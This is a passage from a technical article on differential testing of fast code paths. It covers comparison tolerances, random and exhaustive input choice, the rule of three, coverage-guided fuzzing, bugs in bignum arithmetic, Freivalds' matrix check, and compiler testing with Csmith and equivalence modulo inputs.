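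The right tolerance also depends on the number of operations. Rounding errors go up as often as down and partly cancel, so the error in a sum of N terms tends to grow with √N, not N. Shah and Shrestha set their absolute tolerance for sums at about 4ε√N times the scale of the data, where ε is the relative spacing of numbers in the format (about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers). With a million terms, ε√N alone is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) concludes that KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is too strict for kernels that add in a different order. Yet a softmax kernel that returns all zeros passes at that same tolerance. The √N estimate can also fail, for instance when all the terms are identical and every rounding goes the same way.

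Testers can also set a tolerance by measuring the errors of code they already know to be correct. In a companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar set it at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of those errors. Shah and Shrestha report that this raised detection of faulty runs from 73% to 82% and wrongly rejected 20 of 1,882 correct ones. In Xinyi Shi's experiments, however, it rejected between 31% and 41% of correct runs against PyTorch references. A tolerance that fits the inputs used to set it may not fit others. For one kernel, the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct run was 20 times larger on rows of near-zero values than on ordinary random data, because the kernel divides by a measure of how large the row's values are.

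Xinyi Shi's tool computes a separate tolerance for every output number. The tester writes a reference that states where the kernel may round and to what format. The tool runs this reference in 64-bit arithmetic and calculates how much error those roundings could have produced in each value. In the main experiments, it rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct code and detected 116 of 124 inserted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four sets of fixed tolerances. Writing the annotated reference takes effort, and the guarantees depend on assumptions about the hardware, but the effort may be worthwhile for widely used code.

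Goldberg points out that under any tolerance, a can be close to b and b close to c without a being close to c. A programmer who compares each new version only with the previous one can therefore approve ten small changes that add up to a large error. Comparing every version with the original reference prevents this.

### Outputs that change from run to run

When a program's results vary from run to run, the cleanest solution is to give both versions the same random seed and a fixed clock. Where that is impossible, the tester can measure the variation. X's *Diffy* (2015) describes a tool that tests web services by sending each request to the new code and to two copies of the old code. It counts how often the old copies disagree with each other and how often the new code disagrees with an old copy. If the two rates are about the same, it treats the new code's differences as noise.

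This method would have helped the Google team whose test reported a regression between identical programs. But it can miss errors in the noisy parts of an output. Suppose the old code returns true or false at random, with equal probability, and a bug makes the new code always return true. Two copies of the old code disagree half the time, and so do the old and new code. To find this bug, the tester has to compare how often each version returns true.

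### Inputs with no defined result

The summing functions' task is defined only for n up to 92,681. At n = 100,000, f and g both return 705,082,704, although the true sum is 5,000,050,000. At n = 120,000 they disagree. Because both inputs are outside the defined range, a tester can't use either the agreement or the disagreement to judge whether g is correct.

The usual remedy is a validator, a program that rejects inputs outside the specification before either version runs. When Wang and colleagues ran validators on the 1.18 million generated inputs in CodeContests, only 67.1% passed. Shi and colleagues also require the official solution to handle an input successfully before they use it to judge other programs. Xinyi Shi's tool has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for inputs on which it cannot calculate a finite error bound. The fast path should, however, reproduce a documented error message,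 because that is a defined result. Compilers need another rule, refinement, because their input programs may leave some results undefined on purpose.

### What a looser rule lets through

Requiring exact equality would reject most parallel sums. A tolerance can allow for their differences, but one loose enough to accept every correct run may also accept incorrect results. *MKEvolve* tested a standard component of language models in 16-bit arithmetic, with six deliberately inserted bugs. An absolute tolerance (atol) of 0.01 rejected every correct run. An atol of 0.1 accepted them all but never caught two of the bugs and usually missed another. Xinyi Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances on one library. None of those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs on every group of inputs caught more than 31 of the 53 faults, while the tool with separate tolerances caught 50.

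Programmers tend to loosen their tests over time. Xinyi Shi searched the histories of eleven kernel libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One current test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. Another, with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5 for most of its cases, missed a bug that made a kernel read from the wrong place in memory. Developers may loosen tolerances more often because a false alarm holds up someone's work immediately, while nobody notices a missed error until later.

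The two bugs that *MKEvolve* never caught at a tolerance of 0.1 were a faster approximation of a mathematical function and a running total kept in 16 bits instead of 32. A programmer might make either change on purpose to speed up the code. Checking each intermediate step with its own tolerance exposed the approximation in every run, but still did not expose the 16-bit total. Such a change is a bug if it makes the code less accurate than its users need, so someone has to decide the required accuracy before choosing the tolerance.

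## Choosing inputs, and what a run without mismatches shows

Even with the right comparison rule, a tester learns only about the inputs tested. The chance of finding a bug depends on how many inputs the tester runs and, often more, on how the tester chooses them.

### The chance of finding a mismatch

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, and let p be the probability that an input drawn this way produces a mismatch. A single test misses the bug with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all N of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one mismatch is

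1 − (1 − p)^N.

The value of p depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the code. For the unguarded formula g, with n drawn uniformly from 0 to 92,681, p is 27,146/92,682, or about 0.293, so ten tests all miss the bug with probability 0.707¹⁰, or about 3%. If the tester draws n only from 1 to 1,000, p is zero, and no number of tests will find the bug.

The guard "n at most 65,536" leaves a single failing input, so under uniform testing p is 1/92,682. The chances of finding each bug are then:

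| Uniform random tests | No guard | Guard off by one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.1% |
| 92,682 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 277,650 | almost 100% | 95% |

Testing every input once would take 92,682 tests and would be certain to find the off-by-one guard. Random testing needs three times as many tests to find it 95% of the time, because random draws repeat inputs. The same ratio holds for any large set of inputs in which only one input causes a mismatch. Ruling out rare mismatches with random testing therefore takes many more tests than finding common ones.

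Many tests of a guarded fast path may be wasted. When the guard rejects an input, the guarded function h runs the reference f, so the test compares f with itself. If the guard accepts 1% of random inputs, 10,000 tests run the fast path only about 100 times. A tester should count how many tests reach the fast path, or draw only inputs that the guard accepts.

### The rule of three

Most test runs on finished code end without a mismatch, and the same formula then gives an upper bound on p, the probability that a single test finds a mismatch. N independent tests find no mismatch with probability (1 − p)^N. This equals 5% when N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the solution is p ≈ 3/N. If p were any larger, a run without mismatches would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Such a run therefore puts p below about 3/N at 95% confidence,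 a result known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and showing that p is below one in a thousand takes 4,603 tests.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial reported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an effect nobody observed look more frequent than it is. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true value may be far lower or zero. A tester who wants an estimate instead must assume, before testing, how reliable the code is likely to be. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine such assumptions with the test results. In the simplest version, where every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the expected value of p after N tests without a failure is 1/(N + 2).

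By the rule of three, 100 random iterations without a mismatch, the Linux kernel's default, put the probability p that a random test finds a mismatch below 3% with 95% confidence. The 1,000 iterations in the checkasm example put it below 0.3%. Sturgis's microcode crashed as soon as he installed it in a live system, although his final run of 150,000 tests would put p below one in 50,000 if the tests were independent.

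The rule was correct, but it bounds p only for the distribution that produced the tests, and the live system produced different sequences of operations. The rule also covers only mismatches, so it does not account for the three bugs that the microcode shared with the simulation.

### Both sides of the guard

A guard shows where the program switches from one version to the other, and the easiest precaution is to test around that point. For the guard "n at most 65,536", that means running 65,535, 65,536 and 65,537. Since 65,536 produces a mismatch, these three tests are certain to find a bug that 277,650 random tests would miss 5% of the time.

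If a guard is too wide, the input most likely to show it is the last one the guard accepts. Testing both sides of the guard's boundary saves the tester from working out which input that is, and it also runs the fallback, which someone may have broken while adding the fast path. Comparing outputs won't reveal a guard that is too narrow, because the answers are all correct. To find one, the tester has to measure running time or count how often the fast path runs.

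Testing the inputs beside the guard works well for g because g fails on every allowed input from 65,536 upward, so the last input accepted by any guard that is too wide will fail. When the failing inputs are scattered, the inputs beside the guard may all pass. Fast code also has its own boundaries within the range the guard accepts. FFmpeg's ARM functions failed only for certain remainders, and testing every length from 1 to 32 would have covered those cases.

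In arithmetic on very large integers, each number occupies several machine words, and a word whose bits are all ones is a boundary value. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Montgomery multiplication bug in OpenSSL?* recalled a fault in OpenSSL's division code that appeared only with such a word. It was discovered when the software classified a proven prime as not prime. Random numbers rarely contain such words, so testers construct inputs containing them by hand. The test files of BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, include signatures made of two unusually small integers, which some libraries cannot verify, and message hashes with long runs of zeros or ones.

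### Trying every input

If a program has few enough possible inputs, a tester can run them all. A function of one 32-bit floating-point number has 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. Bruce Dawson's 2014 blog post, *There's Only Four Billion Floats—So Test Them All!*, argues that this is practical because a computer can test them all in about ninety seconds. A comment in the source code of Oil Shell, a command-line shell, recommends his method and reports that a single-threaded run took 12 minutes. Firefox's source code contains a test, run only when a developer requests it, that splits all the 32-bit patterns into batches of a million and spreads them over every processor core.

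Leaving out special values such as NaNs would save little time and could hide bugs. Only about 16.8 million of the 32-bit floating-point bit patterns, or 0.4%, are NaNs, but one repaired function for rounding numbers up failed only on NaNs.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of input bits. At Dawson's speed, testing all pairs of 32-bit numbers, or all values of a single 64-bit number, would take about 12,000 years. Sometimes mathematics can reduce the work. A programmer looking for the largest rounding error in multiplying two complex numbers started with four 32-bit values, which have 2¹²⁸ combinations. Multiplying the values by two does not affect the relative error, so he could ignore most of the combinations. With some simple limits on the rest, about a hundred billion remained, which his laptop tested in a few hours.

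The programmer can also test a copy of the program that uses smaller integers. With 8-bit integers, which hold values up to 255, the sum from 1 to n fits for n up to 22, but n(n + 1) overflows from n = 16. The 8-bit version of g therefore fails on 7 of its 23 allowed inputs, about 30%, for the same reason as the 32-bit version. The programmer has to write the code so that the integer width can change, and a mistake in a constant such as 65,536 may have no 8-bit counterpart.

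### Inputs that meet the program's conditions

Many programs accept only inputs of a certain form. Binary search, for example, requires a sorted list. If a tester generates lists of ten different numbers in random order, only one in 3,628,800 will be sorted. Discarding the rest would waste almost all the work, so a good generator builds valid inputs directly, in this case by sorting each list. It should also choose the search target from the list about half the time. A random 32-bit number would almost never be in the list, so the tests would almost never check what happens when the target is found.

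Writing such a generator for every program takes time. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *DIFUZZI*, have a language model do it. Their tool works in four steps:

1. The model reads the reference program and one or more example inputs, then writes a generator that turns arbitrary bytes into valid inputs.
2. The tool tries the generator on 100 random byte sequences. If the generator crashes or the reference cannot process its output, the tool returns the errors to the model, which gets up to three attempts.
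3. A fuzzer supplies bytes to the generator, and the tool runs both programs on each resulting input.
4. The tool stops after 1,000 different inputs or 60 seconds and reports the share on which the programs agreed.

Of about 459,000 generated inputs, only 8 made the reference fail. This is limited evidence that the inputs were valid, because a reference can also finish normally on invalid ones. Binary search, for example, usually does so on an unsorted list and returns a meaningless answer, so a generator that doesn't sort its lists could pass the check. Dristi and Dwyer's example generator does sort, but it produces only lists without repeated numbers, so its tests don't cover repeats, which the real program may have to handle.

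The researchers tried the tool on 500 pairs of programs. In half of the pairs, the second program was a copy of the reference with one small deliberate change. The tool detected all the changed copies that the benchmarks' own tests could distinguish from the reference. Where a person or a model had written the second program separately, it detected 92%. In the other 8%, the programs agreed on every input the tool tried, although the benchmarks' tests showed they differed.

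### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Differential fuzzing is differential testing on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The simplest fuzzers generate each input afresh. Coverage-guided fuzzers learn from earlier inputs by recording which parts of the code each one runs:

1. Start with a few sample inputs.
2. Choose one and alter it slightly, for instance by flipping a bit or inserting a byte.
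3. Run both programs on the result and compare their outputs.
4. If the input made either program run code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose a program runs a faulty piece of code only when eight particular bytes have the right values, and it checks them one at a time. A uniform random input passes all eight checks once in 2⁶⁴ tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer detects when an input passes the first check, because the program then runs the second, and makes further changes to that input. Changing one random byte to a random value passes the next check with probability 1/8 × 1/256, or once in 2,048 tries. If the fuzzer always works from its latest success, it passes all eight checks in about 16,000 tries. If the program compares all eight bytes in one step, the fuzzer can't detect a partial match and loses this advantage.

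Coverage guidance can close gaps like the one in Sturgis's tests, which never ran some of his microcode, but it would do little for the summing formula. g has no branches, so it runs the same instructions for 65,536 as for 10, and coverage can't distinguish the two inputs. Hanno Böck describes the same problem with cryptographic code in the Fuzzing Project's *Fuzzing Math*. Programmers often write such code without branches so that an attacker cannot learn a secret from its timing. When Böck fuzzed OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a way of authenticating messages, the fuzzer found only two paths, whereas it usually found dozens within seconds.

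A fuzzer can instead be guided by the size of the difference between two runs. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) describes DifFuzz, a tool for finding code whose resource use reveals a secret. It runs a program twice with different secrets and looks for inputs that widen the difference in resource use. A tester of numerical code could similarly search for inputs that increase the gap between the fast and slow outputs. That works when the error grows gradually, but with g it jumps from zero to 2³¹ in a single step.

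The rule of three does not apply to a coverage-guided run, because the inputs are not independent. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) models them as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each item depends on the one before. A tester who wants the 3/N limit can follow the fuzzing with a separate run of independent inputs.

*STADS* (2018) applies to fuzzing the methods ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. It treats each path through the program as a species and estimates the probability U that the next input will follow a new path. If every undiscovered vulnerability lies on a new path, the probability that the next input reveals such a vulnerability is at most U. After 100 hours of one fuzzing run, U was about 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one new path per 50 million inputs.

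This limit can fail for mismatches, because the same path may produce both right and wrong answers, as in g. Even for new paths and crashes, early estimates significantly understated the remaining risk, according to later work described in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). One reason is that the fuzzer keeps changing its distribution of inputs in response to earlier results.

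### Inputs that separate two versions

When the fast path is a change to existing code, the tester knows which lines are new and can target them with tests. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that does this for Python projects. It takes a pull request (a proposed code change) and uses a language model to write tests that behave differently before and after the change.

The tool first lists the changed functions. Some of them are private, meaning that users are not supposed to call them directly, so it traces back through their callers to public functions that lead there. The model receives this information with the change itself and writes about twenty tests. The tool runs them on both versions, repeats each run to discard tests with unstable results, and calculates what Hu and colleagues call union coverage:

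(changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new version) / (all changed lines in both versions)

If some changed lines have not run, the tool picks the test that came closest to reaching them, marks those lines in the code, and prompts the model for more tests. It stops when the tests have covered every changed line or a round brings no improvement.

DiffTestGen found differences in behaviour in 350 of 439 pull requests from four projects, while an earlier tool, Testora, found them in 251. Letting Testora write about five times as many tests, so that it ran 4.45 times as many as DiffTestGen, raised its total only to 277. Most of the gain came from telling the model how to reach the changed code, which on its own raised Testora's total to 330. Feedback about lines the tests missed, on its own, raised it to 261.

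Most of these differences were intentional, since programmers usually submit a change to alter what the software does. The researchers looked more closely at 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference and confirmed five bugs. For a fast path, every difference would be suspect, so the tool's results would need less sorting. But the differences may be harder to find. A test of g with n = 10 covers 100% of the new formula's lines and finds no mismatch. Unless the model also tries a large n, the tool will stop without finding one.

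### Shrinking a failing input

A random failing input is often large and full of irrelevant detail. Shrinking means simplifying it step by step while checking that the mismatch remains. Suppose a fuzzer finds that the two functions for counting different items disagree on [7, 3, "a", 12], where the fast version raises an exception:

1. Remove 7. The functions still disagree on [3, "a", 12], so leave it out.
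2. Remove 3. They still disagree on ["a", 12], so leave that out too.
3. Remove "a". They agree on [12], so put "a" back.
4. Remove 12. They agree on ["a"], so put 12 back.

The result, ["a", 12], points to the cause, a list that mixes text with numbers.

When the input is a single number, the tester can repeatedly halve the interval between an input that passes and one that fails. If f and g agree at 0 but differ at 81,347, this leads to 65,536 in at most 17 comparisons. Most programmers will recognize 65,536 as 2¹⁶ and suspect an overflow, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw only 81,347.

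Each simplified input must still be valid. Removing items from a sorted list leaves it sorted, but replacing them with smaller numbers may not. A shrinker that accepts any mismatch can also switch from one bug to another, so it helps to require the same kind of mismatch, such as the same exception. Sturgis's repeated halving served a related purpose for long sequences of operations. Shrinking is more complicated when the inputs are programs, as in compiler testing.

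### OpenSSL's squaring bug

Some bugs are so rare that uniform random testing has no realistic chance of finding them. In a January 2015 advisory, OpenSSL (2015) disclosed that its widely used encryption library could return a wrong result when squaring large integers (CVE-2014-3570). The advisory gives the probability of a wrong result on a random input as 1/2⁶⁴ on the one affected 32-bit platform and 1/2¹²⁸ on the affected 64-bit platforms. At a billion tests a second, a 95% chance of seeing the bug would take about 1,750 years on the 32-bit platform and 3 × 10²² years on the 64-bit platforms.

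The developers of libsecp256k1, a cryptographic library for Bitcoin, were comparing their arithmetic with OpenSSL's on random inputs when the two gave different results for the square of the same number. Maxwell (2015), in *libsecp256k1 testing*, explains that the developers had used specially formed random numbers, a technique he had brought from his work on an audio format. The library's test code, shown in Bitcoin Core's documentation, has one function that produces ordinary random bytes and another that produces bytes with long runs of zeros and ones.

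Inputs with long runs of one bits are useful for testing carries. Adding one to a word full of ones turns it into zeros and carries into the next word, just as adding one to 999 changes every digit. Code that mishandles an unusual carry may fail only when certain words are all ones. In a uniform random number, the probability that two given 64-bit words are both all ones is 1/2¹²⁸. If a generator instead fills each word with ones independently a quarter of the time, the probability is 1/16.

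When a similar mistake had turned up in another library, some people said that only an audit, not random tests, could find such a bug. Maxwell was proud to have a counterexample. But his success depended on guessing what kind of number would cause trouble, and the same tests could have missed an equally rare bug with a different trigger.

Ralph-Philipp Weinmann later found the squaring bug again with american fuzzy lop, a coverage-guided fuzzer, by comparing the square of x with x multiplied by x. Böck then used that fuzzer to compare OpenSSL with the libgcrypt library and found a new bug in OpenSSL's modular exponentiation, an operation that much encryption relies on. The bug was only in the assembly code optimized for one family of processors.

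In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, Peter Gutmann pointed out that a multiplication function may call the squaring function when its two inputs are equal, in which case Weinmann's comparison tests squaring against itself. In the same discussion, Tim Newsham suggested collecting inputs that had exposed bugs in one library and trying them on others, which takes almost no work once the inputs exist. For example, the fix for another OpenSSL squaring bug, *CVE-2021-4160*, includes a 256-bit number that triggers it, so a single test can now check for a bug that is hard to find by chance.

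Finding good fixed inputs can take a lot of computing. Maxwell ran more than a trillion random inputs through some of libsecp256k1's arithmetic and recorded the outcome of every comparison in the code (gmaxwell, 2015, *Adds 32 static test vectors for scalar mul, sqr, inv*). He then found the smallest set that covered the same outcomes, along with special values such as 0, 1 and −1. The set has 32 inputs and takes only a moment to run.

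A bug that random inputs rarely trigger can still be harmful, because an attacker can choose the inputs. The Go programming language had a carry bug in its fast assembly code for P-256, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. *Squeezing a key through a carry bit* (Devlin and Valsorda, 2018) puts the probability of a wrong result at 2⁻³². At a million tests a second, random testing would have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch in about three and a half hours. *The PARIS256 Attack* (2018), by the same two researchers, shows how to recover a private key by sending inputs chosen to trigger the bug with a probability much higher than 2⁻³².

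### Random checks with a guarantee

For a few problems, a random check can limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer without any assumption about the inputs. One example is the check of matrix multiplication that Freivalds published in 1977. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) describes it as one of the most popular demonstrations of the power of randomization.

Suppose a fast program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. Freivalds's check is cheaper:

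1. Choose a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Calculate Br, then A(Br).
3. Calculate Cr.
4. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Freivalds' algorithm checks the product of two n × n matrices with three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² ordinary multiplications, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes. It never rejects a correct product. *A Simplified Proof For The Application Of Freivalds' Technique* (2009) proves that it accepts an incorrect product with probability at most 1/2.

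Let D = AB − C, the matrix of errors. If C is wrong, D has some nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. The check accepts only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals d × r_j plus terms that depend on the other entries of r. With those other entries fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes entry i by d, so it cannot be zero for both values. The two values are equally likely, so the check detects the error with probability at least 1/2.

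Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the fast program returns 51 instead of 50:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accepts |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejects |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejects |

One round catches the error half the time. The usual improvement, described in *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022), is to repeat the check k times and accept the product only if it passes every round. With a new random r each time, a wrong product passes all k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the chance of accepting a wrong product is less than one in a million.

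This limit holds for every pair of matrices A and B, including one that an attacker picked, because the randomness is in r, which the tester controls and nobody else must be able to predict. The rule of three's limit, by contrast, covers only inputs drawn like the ones in the test. A program can also use Freivalds's check at run time, by checking each product from the fast path and calling the fallback if the check rejects it. It would then almost never return a wrong product, even if testing had missed the input that causes one.

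The check can be stronger when the arithmetic is done in a finite field, a number system with a fixed number of elements in which division works. *Maverick* (2026), which covers how to verify the work of a remote computer running a language model, draws the entries of r from the whole field. A wrong product then passes with probability at most one divided by the number of elements, so a single round can be enough. But the check saves no work when a matrix is multiplied by a single column, because it takes as much work as the multiplication itself.

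The guarantee is weaker for floating-point numbers. Rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is as accurate as the format allows, so the tester needs a tolerance. Errors smaller than the tolerance can pass every round.

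## Testing compilers with random programs

Compilers are harder to test with random inputs than most software, because each input is itself a program and has to obey the rules of a programming language. But they need such tests, since an optimizing compiler consists largely of fast paths. As it translates source code into instructions for a processor, it applies a long series of optimizations, each of which speeds up a particular pattern of code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give a common outline for them:

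```
analysis
if (safety check) {
    transformation
}
```

This is the guarded form, with the safety check as the guard and the transformed code as the fast path. Code that fails the check stays as it was. The most common cause of the bugs they found was a wrong safety check. For example, LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, shortens the condition "x = a or x < b" to "x < b" when a and b are constants with a < b. The check should have failed for a = 0 and b = −3, but one version of LLVM compared them as unsigned numbers, which made −3 into 4,294,967,293. The check passed, and the compiled program treated the condition as false when x was 0.

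To find such bugs, a tester compiles one program in two ways, runs both versions and compares what they print. The second version can come from a different compiler, or from the same compiler at a different optimization level. An option sets the level, usually from -O0, which turns the optimizer off, to -O3. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* points out that most compiler bugs don't affect unoptimized code, so the -O0 version is a convenient reference.

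All optimization levels of one compiler share some code, however. Yang and colleagues found that the GCC compiler in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a test of whether a signed 1 was greater than an unsigned 255. The result was wrong at every level, so only a comparison with another compiler could reveal the bug.

### Seven levels of valid input

McKeeman tested C compilers at DIGITAL, a computer manufacturer, and distinguished seven levels of input:

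| Level | Each test is | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed on a line too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Random words, numbers and spaces | One compiler could not read 0x000001 with too many leading zeros |
| 3 | A grammatically correct program | One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1 |
| 4 | A program that also declares its names and uses types correctly | Some programs compiled and ran |
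| 5 | A program that obeys every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs ran, but many stopped abnormally, usually on a division by zero |
| 6 | A program that also breaks no rule while it runs | Mismatches became more trustworthy |
| 7 | A program that follows a partly handwritten model | Programs printed their variables before finishing |

Tests at the lowest levels rarely get past the part of the compiler that reads the text. The higher levels matter most for fast paths because only programs that compile exercise the optimizer. The divisions by zero at level 5 occurred because comparisons in C return 0 or 1, so a random expression is often zero.

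McKeeman reached level 6 by checking each program on which two compilers disagreed. His system generated the program again with each arithmetic operator replaced by a call to a function that first checked whether the operation was legal. If a check failed, the system discarded the test.

Most of the bugs were in the compilers DIGITAL used for comparison, though a significant number were in its own. One test declared a variable with 10,000 nested parentheses around its name and brought down a shared server.

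### Why each program needs a single meaning

Undefined behaviour is behaviour for which the language requires no particular result, so a compiler may do anything. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds, including signed integer overflow. It also has 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, where a compiler may choose among several results and need not be consistent.

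Signed overflow is undefined in C, so two correct compilers can give different results for (x + 1) > x when x is the largest signed integer. One may add 1, get the most negative integer and return 0. Another may skip the addition and return 1, since x + 1 is greater than x whenever C defines the result. A mismatch here is therefore not evidence of a bug. Large random programs nearly always contain undefined behavior unless their generator prevents it. McKeeman's checks covered only a small fraction of the kinds of undefined behavior in C.

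Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, writes C programs that have only one meaning. It works like this:

1. Create some random structure types, which group several values together.
2. Start a function. At each point, choose a construct such as an assignment or a loop from a table of probabilities, and reject it if C does not allow it there.
3. Choose a variable or function for the construct to use, or create a new one.
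4. Fill in the parts of the construct in the same way.
5. Update a record of where each pointer may point.
6. Run safety checks on the new code. Keep it if it passes, and otherwise discard it and try again.
7. When every function is complete, add a main function that calls the first one, then computes and prints a checksum.

Csmith applies some safeguards while generating a program and builds others into the program itself. During generation, it tracks which memory locations each expression may read or change. In `p + func()`, for instance, C does not specify which side the program evaluates first, so if `func` might change `p`, Csmith discards the call and generates something else. In the generated program, where a signed addition might overflow, Csmith inserts a call to a function that checks for overflow first. It can also force an array index into range by taking a remainder.

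Code in a loop body can make earlier code in the body unsafe on the next iteration. For example, if the body stores a number through a pointer and later sets the pointer to null, the second iteration would write through a null pointer. Csmith therefore analyses each loop again once it is complete and deletes code from the end until the loop is safe.

Compilers may also differ in ways that their documentation must state, such as the number of bits in an int. Programs generated by Csmith can depend on these differences because realistic C code does, so testers can compare only compilers that make the same choices.

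### Checksums, votes and reduction

Csmith's programs take no input, and their main output is a checksum that combines the final values of all non-pointer global variables into a single number. The tester compares two versions by comparing their checksums, which misses errors in values that never affect those variables. About 10% of the programs appear to run forever, and the tester stops them after a time limit.

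With three or more compilers, Yang and colleagues treated the most common checksum as correct. This method can pick a wrong answer if programs fail together, as the 27 student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often did. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong answer, or even two unrelated compilers produce the same one. They attribute this to most bugs being in the optimizer, which works on an internal form of the program that varies a lot from one compiler to another. Comparing checksums would not have revealed a mistake that all the compilers made. But it would have revealed partial agreement on wrong answers, and the absence of such agreement is good evidence that compilers are more independent than the student programs were.

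A failing program may be thousands of lines long, and compiler developers ignore reports based on programs of that size. McKeeman had already built a system to shorten failing programs automatically. It tried 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change that preserved the failure. It typically cut a program of 500 or 600 lines to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations.

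Delta debugging, the usual general method, removes large chunks of text first and then smaller ones. According to *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, it stops when it cannot remove any single line, word or character without losing the bug.

This can go wrong with C. If the reducer deletes the line that sets a variable's initial value, the shorter program may read whatever happens to be in memory. It can then print different numbers when compiled with different compilers, and the reducer keeps the change because the outputs still differ, even though the difference no longer shows a bug. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) designed three reducers for C programs. They report that the best one produced results more than 25 times smaller on average than those of the other two or of the tool that compiler developers used most.

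### Three years of Csmith

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. Yang and colleagues put the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries and machines.

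Of these bugs, 23 in GCC and LLVM also appeared at -O0, so turning the optimizer off would not have avoided them all. Large test programs, averaging 81 kilobytes, exposed the most distinct crashes in a day, perhaps because more language features interact in a long program.

One of the eleven was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that much of it was correct. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in a part that the proof didn't cover. One made the expression −1 <= (1 && x) return 0, although the right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, both greater than −1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the oversized numbers.

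CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could find no wrong-code errors in the version under development. It also found no optimizer bugs in CompCert, though it found them in every other compiler tested. This is strong evidence that proving optimizations correct prevents bugs, but a verified compiler still needs tests because Csmith did find bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

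Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to the compilers' existing test suites raised the share of lines that the tests ran only from 75.13% to 75.58% for GCC and from 74.54% to 74.69% for Clang, less than the researchers had expected. The programs found bugs mainly in code that other tests had already run, but with different values or in different combinations. Line coverage does not measure such differences, as with the summing formula g.

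### Changing code that never runs

Csmith needed about 40,000 lines of code, much of it to keep programs valid. Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a way to get new valid programs from old ones with only about 1,500. Two programs are equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if they give the same output on every input in I:

P(i) = Q(i) for all i in I.

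They may behave differently on any other input. Consider this version of the summing loop:

```c
unsigned sum(unsigned n) {
    unsigned total = 0;
    for (unsigned i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        if (total > 1000) total = 0;
        total += i;
    }
    return total;
}
```

When n is 10, the total never goes above 55, so the program never resets it to zero. A tester can delete "total = 0" and the result must still be 55. But the compiler has to produce code that works for every n, so the deletion changes how it can optimize the function. Without the reset, the function is a plain sum, and Clang can replace the loop with a formula. The two versions therefore test different fast paths but must give the same answer for n = 10.

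Le and colleagues' tool, Orion, automates this:

1. Compile a program without optimization, run it, and record its output and which lines ran.
2. Delete some of the statements that did not run, choosing them at random. Make about eight such variants.
3. Compile each variant at several optimization levels, run it on the same input, and compare its output with the recorded one.

This method needs only one compiler, and deleting code that never runs cannot introduce undefined behaviour on the tested input. In one case, Orion started with a program from GCC's test suite that every compiler handled correctly. The deletions made a function small enough for Clang to inline. One optimization then used a four-byte load to read a three-byte structure. Another treated reading the extra byte as undefined behaviour and removed the code that filled in the structure.

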